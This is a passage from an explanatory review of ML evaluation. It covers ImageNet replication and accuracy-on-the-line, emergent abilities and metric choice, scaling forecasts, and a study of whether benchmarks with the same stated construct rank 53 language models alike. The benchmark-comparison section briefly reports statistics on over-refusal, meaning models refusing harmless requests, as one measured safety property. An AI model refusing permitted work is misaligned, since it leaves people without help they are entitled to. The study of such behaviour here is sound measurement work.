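| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

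The changes in rank among the top models mean little, because each accuracy has a margin of error of almost one percentage point and the gaps between those models are smaller than that. The replication supports using ImageNet to tell a strong model from a mediocre one, but it provides little evidence about the order of the best few.

Chance cannot explain a drop of this size. Overfitting to the old test set was a more serious candidate, but it should have produced diminishing returns, with later gains on the old images bringing ever smaller gains on the new ones. The fitted line showed the opposite:

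new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2,

in percentage points. A lead of 10 points on the old images became a lead of about 11 on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images that Recht and colleagues also rebuilt, the slope was 1.69. They noted that these results do not exclude a form of overfitting that costs every model about the same amount.

They favoured the explanation that the new images were slightly harder. To test how much the choice of images mattered, they made two more test sets from the same candidates, using images that more workers had picked. In the matched set, the mean selection frequency (the share of workers who picked an image) was 0.73, and average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original. In the two additional sets, average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original at a mean frequency of 0.85 and 2.1 points above it at 0.93. Average accuracy therefore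 varied by about 14 points across the three sets, although all of them contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source.

Matching selection frequencies may have made the new test set harder than intended. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that nobody can measure an image's selection frequency exactly. If seven of ten workers select a photograph, its true frequency might be 0.6 or 0.8, and 0.6 is more likely if the Flickr pool contains more photographs at 0.6 than at 0.8. ImageNet's creators had already filtered their images, so an original image with the same measured frequency probably has a higher true frequency. Matching the measured frequencies would then produce a new set with lower true frequencies, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy without changing the models' ranking.

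The labels also limit the ranking. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' accuracy on the original labels with their accuracy on a new, more careful set of labels.

Among the weaker half of the models, accuracy on ImageNet's original labels and accuracy on the new labels rose together in a clear linear relation. The relation weakened among the stronger models. Several of these already agreed with the new labels better than the original labels did, which made the original labels a poorer standard than the models they were meant to check.

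### A straight line after a transformation

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked whether the same regularity held for larger changes than a rebuilt test set. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on images like its training data with its accuracy on images from a different distribution. The relation was close to

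Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + b.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal or probit transform, turns that share back into z. Φ⁻¹ maps 50% to 0, 80% to about 0.84 and 90% to about 1.28. A straight line can fit raw accuracies only over a limited range because they cannot exceed 100%, a ceiling the transform removes.

On an invented line with a = 0.9 and b = −0.4, a model at 80% on the original test set gets 0.9 × 0.84 − 0.4, or about 0.36, which corresponds to 64% on the new one. A model at 90% gets 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.4, or about 0.75, which corresponds to 77%. The second model still scores higher, but the gap grows from 10 points to 13. A buyer who needs 75% on the new images would need a model with about 88% on the original ones, if the line is known and applies to that model.

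Recht and colleagues had already described a simple way in which such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the model labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy over the whole test set is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The transform removes the outer Φ, so transformed accuracy rises linearly with skill. This holds for both test sets, even if their μ and σ differ, so transformed accuracy on the second is a linear function of transformed accuracy on the first. The slope is √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1), and the intercept is (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1). The invented line above would result if σ rose from 1 to about 1.21 and the average image became about 0.63 harder.

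Recht and colleagues did not offer this as the true explanation, but it shows that a perfect line would require a single number to describe each model's skill and the same images to be hard for every model. A single number is not enough if some models rely on the background of a photograph and others on the object.

The next table gives some of Miller and colleagues' results. R² is the share of the variation in transformed accuracy that the line accounts for.

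| Original data | What changed in the new data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images from another source (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst-performing region | 162 | 0.984 |
| YCB household objects | Lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
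| iWildCam animal photos, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam animal photos, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. The high R² values partly reflect the wide range of models in the sample.

### Weak and reversed relations

The linear relationship between accuracy on the original and new test sets was very weak for Camelyon17, a tumour detection task on breast tissue images, where the new images come from another hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Miller and colleagues suspected that it arose because many images from the same slide are near-copies, leaving far fewer independent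 test cases than the number of images suggests. An experiment with near-copies of CIFAR-10 images supported this explanation.

Random noise also weakened the relation. When Miller and colleagues added noise to each CIFAR-10 pixel independently, R² was only 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern across pixels as the images. A simple change to the images can therefore disturb the ranking more than a change of image source.

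On some data, models that are more accurate on the original test set are less accurate on the new one. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found such reversals in real-world data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They warned that in such cases, researchers who select models by their original accuracy will discard the ones that perform best on new data before testing them on it.

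Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that the usual positive relation between original and new accuracy can reverse when some training labels are wrong and the model fits even those labels perfectly, using features that are irrelevant to the task or only happen to go with the right answer. On satellite images, they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, added an artificial link between region and label, and trained more than 400 models. Among models that fitted every training label, higher original accuracy went with lower accuracy on the new data. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when the models did not fit all the noisy labels. The misleading cue alone was therefore not enough to cause the reversal in this experiment, where the label noise was far heavier than most datasets would contain.

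Sanyal and colleagues' mathematical argument concerns a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and chooses a label by the sign of the total. To fit a wrong label, the classifier must put weight on irrelevant features. Each of these does little harm on the original data, but a change in the data can push many of them the wrong way at once. In an invented example, a correct answer has a margin of 2 and each irrelevant feature pushes the total 0.05 the wrong way on average. Fifty such features push it by 2.5, which is more than the margin, and a hundred push it by 5. If every weight is 0.1 and the random part of each feature's change has a standard deviation of 1, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 22% with fifty features and 99% with a hundred. More training data can make this worse, because the same rate of label noise leaves more wrong labels to memorise. In their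 simulations, larger noisy datasets raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it on the new one.

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) used data pooled from several sources, where the link between source and label changes, and measured worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy on the original data did not strongly predict worst-group accuracy after the change, but the size of the change did. Five runs of one method probably differ little in quality, so the lack of a strong correlation is weaker evidence than the spread on Camelyon17.

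### Benchmarks that show the line

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, concluded that a strong line is a reason for concern in benchmarks for robustness to spurious cues, even though it suggests that better models are also better elsewhere. Spurious cues are features that go with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the disease.

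Suppose that one model uses the appearance of the lung and is right 80% of the time at every hospital. Another relies only on the tube and is right 90% of the time at the first hospital and 85% at the second. The tube model scores higher at both hospitals, so the ranking appears to generalise. But among patients not yet treated, the tube model might be right only half the time, far less often than the lung model. Testing on new data from the second hospital does not show whether a model depends on the tube.

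A benchmark can expose this dependence if the spurious link is reversed or weak enough in the new data, according to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derived conditions under which they proved the line disappears, but most of the leading datasets they audited still showed it. *Spawrious* (2023) had made a related criticism of the FMoW satellite benchmark, whose test images come from later years but do not reverse the links between region and label in the training data.

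*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that, across seven datasets, carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as methods designed specifically for new domains. If most such datasets contain no harmful change in spurious cues, those methods had little opportunity to help, so the result does not establish that they add nothing. They might not have helped on a better benchmark either.

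A line indicates that the benchmark does not test for spurious cues in the required way, but the absence of a line does not show that it does, because noise or near-copies can also remove the line. A benchmark with a line may still be a good guide to ordinary use if the cues usually hold there, but it is unsuitable for measuring how robust a classifier is when the cues fail.

Even when models' accuracies on the original and new test sets are positively correlated overall, they can be negatively correlated on part of the new set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, recorded which images each of up to 4,200 models classified correctly. They then searched for the subset of new images with the most negative correlation and checked the result on models not used in the search. For chest X-rays from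 a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000, which contained more patients with certain conditions affecting the lining of the lungs. In the other datasets, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation made up a smaller share of the images, down to 250 of 3,929 in PACS, a set of photographs and drawings.

A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the result needs to be compared with controls. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation. The correlation was still negative, though weaker, when the search and the check used different model families. These checks make a statistical accident unlikely, but they do not establish that spurious cues are the cause. Systematic labelling errors could contribute, since a better model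 disagrees with a wrong label more often.

### Models trained differently

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them further on each task. The selected subsets did not reverse the ranking of these models. Their accuracies on the original images and the subsets were positively correlated in every dataset, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. This may be because the models had not learned the cues of one particular training set, or because they had already seen both sets of images. Either way, whether a ranking holds depends on how the models learned as well as on the images.

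Miller and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2021. Models trained first on ImageNet and then on the task's own images stayed on the usual line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, but followed a different line for iWildCam. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without further training also fell off the usual line, losing less accuracy on the rebuilt test set than expected from their accuracy on the original test set.

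Even if two groups of models each follow a perfect line, a model from one group can beat a model from the other on the original images and lose to it on the new ones. Suppose that conventionally trained models follow the invented line above, and another group follows a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.1. A conventional model at 85% on the original images would reach about 70% on the new ones, while a model from the other group would go from 80% to 77%. Within each group, the original accuracies would still rank the models correctly.

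Real differences between groups of models can be large. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), vision-language models took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on shifted images. The best of them reached 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best self-supervised model trained on large-scale data (self-supervised models learn from images without labels). Part of this advantage may come from familiarity, since a model trained on much of the web has already seen sketches, for example, while one trained only on photographs has not. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained versions of CLIP, a well-known vision-language model, on datasets filtered by visual style. They found that much of CLIP's performance depended on training examples from the supposedly new domains.

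Even within one group of models, ImageNet accuracy is a limited guide to performance on other tasks. When *LOVM* (2023) used it to rank vision-language models for a range of datasets, the ranking was the same for every dataset, although the models' actual order varied. Accuracy is also a poor proxy for a model's ability to recognise that an image belongs to none of the classes it knows. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 models, this ability rose with accuracy up to the level of a standard ResNet-50, with a Spearman correlation of 0.38. Beyond that level the correlation was −0.08. Most of the models in the lower range had undergone adversarial training, which uses deliberately misleading images, so the positive correlation may reflect that method more than accuracy in general.

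Rankings of training methods may carry over to new datasets better than rankings of trained models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an experiment with ImageNot, an alternative to ImageNet with different images. Six well-known learning algorithms that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar gains when trained from scratch on ImageNot. This result helps someone choosing a method to train on their own data, but not someone buying a trained model to use on new data.

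Accuracy levels are still as sensitive to the choice of test set as they were in 2019. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) used a relatively weak model, Gemma-4 12B, to help generate harder versions of existing visual question-answering tests. Accuracy fell for every stronger model tested, and dropped further at each stage of generation. This is less surprising than the drop in the ImageNet replication, because these questions were meant to be difficult.

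Several methods try to predict accuracy on new, unlabelled data, for example from how confident a model is or how often models agree. *ODP Bench* (2025) found that most of them ranked performance well under artificial corruptions but generally failed under natural changes. Finding out how a new kind of model performs on a new kind of image still requires labelling some of those images.

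## Sudden jumps in ability that depend on the metric

In the dispute over emergent abilities, one metric can show an ability appearing suddenly as models grow while another shows it improving steadily, even when the models, tasks and answers are the same. Image classifiers, by contrast, scored differently because researchers changed the images.

### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. The paper collects dozens of examples from published results. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Google's LaMDA models did so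 until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

GPT-3 scored at chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at its largest size of 175 billion parameters. Its developers took this flat curve as a sign that the model's design might be at fault. But PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without a change to that part of the design. The claim drew attention in AI safety because, if abilities can appear in this way, dangerous ones might also appear without warning.

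### How exact match can turn a steady gain into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Its loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, they assumed that loss follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

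loss = (N/c)^α,

where c is a constant and α is negative. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so p = exp(−(N/c)^α). This probability rises smoothly with N.

Exact match gives a point only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent, then

exact-match accuracy = p^L.

Token edit distance gives partial credit by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct an answer. For an answer of L tokens, each correct with probability p, the distance is roughly L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

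| Chance that each token is right | Exact match, 5 tokens | Wrong tokens out of 5 | Exact match, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.50 | 0.000001 |
| 0.65 | 0.12 | 1.75 | 0.0002 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.36 |

With each step down the table, a five-token answer has 0.75 fewer wrong tokens on average, but exact-match accuracy rises by 0.08, then 0.21, then 0.45. For a 20-token answer, nearly all of the gain in accuracy comes in the last step.

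A small test set makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.2% has an 82% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, which would make it appear to lack the ability completely.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that token errors are not independent. If a model that gets one digit of a sum wrong tends to get the others wrong too, its accuracy is higher than p^L. If all the tokens are right or wrong together, accuracy equals p at any length and the metric creates no jump. Exact match therefore distorts the curve more on some tasks than on others.

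### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first asked four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped, but when they scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model had some exact-match accuracy, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts. But the largest model was 26 times the size of the next, so neither metric shows how performance changes between those two sizes.

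Their second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, jumps appeared under only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the jumps. Multiple-choice grade gives a point if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. The 92% figure would be less informative if most tasks used those two metrics.

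Changing the metric on the same tasks gives more direct evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and scored them with the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value for that option, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better.

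Finally, they created jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct images, and the average squared error fell smoothly with size. When they instead measured the share of images whose error was below a chosen threshold, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that the choice of metric can produce a jump, but it doesn't show that metrics produced the jumps reported in language models.

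Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also warned that researchers could find a jump by chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations to search.

The dispute mixes three questions: whether the underlying change is smooth, whether a model's usefulness jumps, and whether anyone can forecast the change. These questions can have different answers for the same model and task.

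### Whether the underlying change is smooth

Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the metric explained the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought exact match was at best a partial explanation, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. Three text-generation tasks also showed jumps under metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE.

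Metrics that give partial credit can also bend a smooth curve, so the result for partial credit is weaker than it looks. If each word matches the reference with probability p, independently, then a four-word sequence matches with probability p⁴, and BLEU is roughly p^2.5. BLEU then rises from 0.18 at p = 0.50 to 0.57 at p = 0.80 and 0.88 at p = 0.95. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, one version of ROUGE also dropped sharply with small increases in the error rate.

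Sudden jumps on classification tasks are harder to attribute to the metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argued that the Brier score can improve without any gain in ability. Suppose one model always gives option A a probability of 1, and another always gives each of four options 0.25. Both ignore the question, and both are right a quarter of the time if the correct answers are spread evenly, but the first has an average Brier score of 1.5 and the second 0.75. A smooth fall from 1.5 to 0.75 may therefore show only that a model has become less overconfident. Schaeffer and colleagues had plotted the Brier score for four BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues estimated that only the largest model beat random guessing on these tasks, assuming the plotted scores were divided by the number of options.

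The probability of the correct answer can mislead in a similar way. In Wei and colleagues' classification tasks, the loss on both the correct and the wrong options fell at first as the models grew. The two losses diverged only at a certain scale, where accuracy also rose. A model can therefore get better at predicting the text of an answer without getting better at choosing between answers.

Du and colleagues also trained their own models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 datasets. They compared scores with training loss instead of model size, which makes sense because size is only one influence on ability. For example, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Scores on eight of the datasets improved from the start. Scores on the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called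 C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese) stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose.

Du and colleagues found the same loss threshold on MMLU and C-Eval when they measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. On both exams, the Brier score was better than random guessing only when loss was below the threshold. This is good evidence that the choice of metric does not explain every sudden jump. They did not report the same check for GSM8K, where scoring by exact match could still explain the flat part of the curve. Performance also rose gradually after the threshold, so the evidence better supports an ability that starts to improve at a threshold than one that appears all at once. The threshold of 2.2 does not apply to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

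*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during single training runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for example, reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. Such changes are less likely to be artefacts of the metric, but a change in the words a small model produces is quite different from a new ability in a large one.

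*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checks to make before researchers call an ability emergent. They should use a continuous score where possible, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove worked examples from them, and look for internal changes that precede the visible jump.

### When only an exact answer is useful

Exact match can be the right metric for a user even if it distorts how the underlying skill appears to grow. Wei and colleagues left a word-unscrambling task out of their comparison of metrics because partial credit for words makes no sense there. Partial credit can also mislead in arithmetic. If the correct sum is 52,417, the answer 92,417 has one wrong digit and is off by 40,000, while 52,398 has three wrong digits and is off by only 19. An accountant could use neither answer, but counting wrong digits gives both partial credit and scores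 the first one higher.

For the accountant, a rise in exact-match accuracy from 3% to 77% makes the model much more useful, even if the probability of getting each token right rose steadily. But the accuracy a model needs to be useful depends on the job. If the accountant needs 95% of five-token answers to be right before relying on the model, each token must be right about 99% of the time, so 77% accuracy is not enough. An editor who corrects drafts by hand saves some work with every error the model avoids, so a metric that gives partial credit comes closer to measuring what the editor needs.

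### Forecasting ability from scale

Some forecasters extrapolate the length of the tasks that models can complete, known as the time horizon, but most of the work on forecasting from scale uses benchmark scores. A sharp rise in such a score can still be predictable. Under the assumptions behind p^L, −ln(accuracy) equals L(N/c)^α, which is itself a power law. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a formula of the same shape fits benchmark results:

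−ln(accuracy) = A / C^a,

where C is training compute, the amount of computation used in training, and A and a are positive constants for each benchmark. They chose the formula because it fitted their data, and did not derive it from token errors. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing counts as zero.

If a is 0.3 and a model scores 10%, models with a hundredth and a tenth of its compute would score 0.01% and 1%. Models with ten, a hundred and a thousand times its compute would score 32%, 56% and 75%. On an ordinary graph, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although every point follows the formula exactly.

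Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested the formula on 12 benchmarks. They fitted it to the smaller training runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, but 5.6 on GSM8K. Forecasts that first predicted loss, and then accuracy from loss, had errors about three times as large as those of direct forecasts. Krajewski and colleagues attributed this to errors accumulating over the two steps.

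The formula was fitted only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. It can therefore predict how an ability will grow once some models have it, but not when a score still at chance will start to rise, which Wei and colleagues had called unpredictable.

The training data also has to stay the same. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models only on a general collection of web text, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Changes in training data may help explain why other researchers found forecasts less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on predicting task performance from loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

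Multiple-choice scoring can also weaken the relationship between a model's score and its training compute. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured this relationship for each question. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When the probabilities were rescaled to cover only the available options, that share fell to 40%. Switching to the Brier score changed the correlations little, but switching to accuracy lowered them further.

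Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the correct one. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and each of three wrong answers 0.2, it chooses correctly. If it instead gives one wrong answer 0.6, it chooses incorrectly, although the correct answer still has a probability of 0.4. A continuous metric that depends on the wrong options can be hard to forecast for the same reason.

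Krajewski and colleagues predicted overall accuracy on ARC Challenge with an average error of 0.7 points, although Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues had thought that such fluctuations would not average out over a benchmark. Accuracy on a whole benchmark can evidently be predictable even if results on many of its questions are not, at least for models trained in the same way.

More recent methods use more information than a single score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a language model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a fitted S-shaped curve. On some of the tasks, accuracy levelled off or fell with scale, and no simple formula captured these patterns.

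Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measured how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps in that solution, so the measure can improve while accuracy is still at chance. They calculated 80 such measures, including how often the expert's token was the model's first choice, with rare tokens weighted more heavily.

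They then ranked 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks. A combination of the proxies had an average Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the models' true accuracy, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. No single proxy worked well on every benchmark, and even the best one, chosen after seeing the models' true accuracy, averaged 0.62. In a separate test, proxies roughly halved the error of forecasts made during training, over an 18-fold increase in compute.

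Patel and colleagues tested each combination on two benchmarks they had not used to fit it, which is a stricter test than most. But some of the benchmarks are very similar. Four of the five splits that held out the AIME mathematics competition still used HMMT, another mathematics competition, for fitting. The correlation of 0.81 is therefore better evidence about new tasks that resemble familiar ones than about an ability that no existing benchmark measures.

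## Fifty-six benchmarks compared by what they claim to measure

A forecast can carry over from one mathematics competition to another because both test much the same skill. For most benchmarks, the only quick way to tell which others are similar is by the name of the construct they claim to measure. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues tested how reliable this is by running 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and checking whether benchmarks with the same stated construct rank the models in the same order.

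### How the comparison worked

The models came from 31 families and included OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and open models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. Seventeen benchmarks covered capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation). The other 39 covered safety properties (refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal of harmless ones, detection of unsafe content, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias). Benchmark papers describe what they measure in many ways, so Desai and colleagues took a short phrase from each paper and grouped similar phrases. For benchmarks already classified in HELM, an earlier large comparison of language models, they used HELM's categories.

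They then removed eight benchmarks whose rankings looked unreliable. Four were saturated, meaning the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the score range. The other four ranked three models differently from HELM, apparently because their scores depended more on answer format than on ability. The instructions for a benchmark called bAbI specified one-word answers, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 models scored zero on all 52. HELM had results for only 14 of the 56 benchmarks, so similar faults could remain in the others.

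Desai and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the model rankings from each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. They then compared the correlations for pairs that shared a construct to those for pairs that did not. This is a looser version of the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

A second analysis used the answers to individual questions on 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. It relied on item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. In its simplest form, the probability that model m answers question i correctly is

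P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_m − b_i))),

where b_i is the difficulty of the question and θ_m is the model's level on a latent trait, a property that nobody observes directly. A model whose level equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One point above, it has a 73% chance, and two points above, 88%.

Desai and colleagues fitted this formula twice to each pair of benchmarks, once with a single θ per model and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the answers and tested how well each version predicted them. Suppose one model is good at algebra and poor at history, and another is the reverse. A single trait would place both in the middle and miss the difference that two traits would capture. If models that are good at algebra are also good at history, a second trait barely improves the predictions.

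They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that the formula gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows how much AUC rose on average with the second trait.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from a second trait |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
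| Reasoning and knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability (reasoning or knowledge) | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Same safety property (all except privacy) | 0.032 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

All of these gains are small. The published intervals around them are narrow (0.010 to 0.011 for reasoning and knowledge), but they come from resampling only the questions, so they don't show how much the gains would change with a different set of 53 models.

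### Safety benchmarks with the same label

Benchmarks of the same capability usually ranked the models in a similar order, whereas benchmarks of the same safety property often did not. The average correlation was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety properties. Among benchmarks of refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs had correlations near or below zero. The gap between capabilities and safety properties was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so old, weak models do not explain it.

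Differences in how the benchmarks define bias can explain some of their disagreement. DiscrimEval tests whether decisions, such as loan approvals, change with a person's race or gender. Another benchmark in the group measures "difference awareness", the ability to treat groups differently where the context calls for it. A model that ignores group membership would do well on DiscrimEval and badly on difference awareness, and both scores could be accurate.

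The system prompt may have added to the disagreement. For the difference-awareness benchmark, it told models to answer as though nobody had revealed any protected characteristics, which seems to work against the skill being tested. Noise may also have lowered the correlations, but Desai and colleagues did not report how reliable each ranking was, which would show by how much.

They do not treat weak agreement as proof that the safety benchmarks are badly made. They compare the benchmarks to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up five signs that need not correlate, so it would make little sense to reject the score when they don't. But the Apgar score includes all five signs, while a developer who reports one bias benchmark has usually measured only one part of bias.

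### Reasoning, knowledge and general ability

Among capability benchmarks other than summarisation, pairs that share a construct had the same average correlation, to two decimal places, as pairs that don't. The answers to individual questions are consistent with this, since a second trait helped slightly less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks.

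Summarisation did stand apart from the other capabilities, but this may be due to its metric. The two summarisation benchmarks are the only ones in the study that use ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference. A model that summarises well in its own words can score poorly on this metric.

The overlap between reasoning and knowledge does not show that they are the same skill, since both can improve as models become larger and newer. Similarly, height and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged 4 to 16, but much less among children of the same age. Desai and colleagues acknowledge not adjusting for general ability, and suggest removing the main dimension of the scores before comparing what is left.

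Kearns made a related adjustment, for model size, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score that size predicted, so size explains some of the agreement but not most of it.

Kearns interpreted the dominant factor as a proxy for model size. It accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, but size explained only about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. The rest could reflect the quality of the training data, the training method or a real general ability.

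Kearns's own statistical model uses size to help estimate abilities and converts scores to a scale that allows for guessing and for the 100% ceiling. With this method, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns links them roughly to simple counting and parsing, to semantic intuition, and to multi-step reasoning.

However, converting the scores without including size produced nearly the same percentages (41%, 37% and 14%). The dominant factor therefore seems to have been removed mainly by the change of scale, not the adjustment for size. Kearns's model also predicted tasks left out of the fitting with a lower average squared error than a rival method, 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the improvement came from a single task. The approach is reasonable, but these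 results do not establish that it separates scale from capability.

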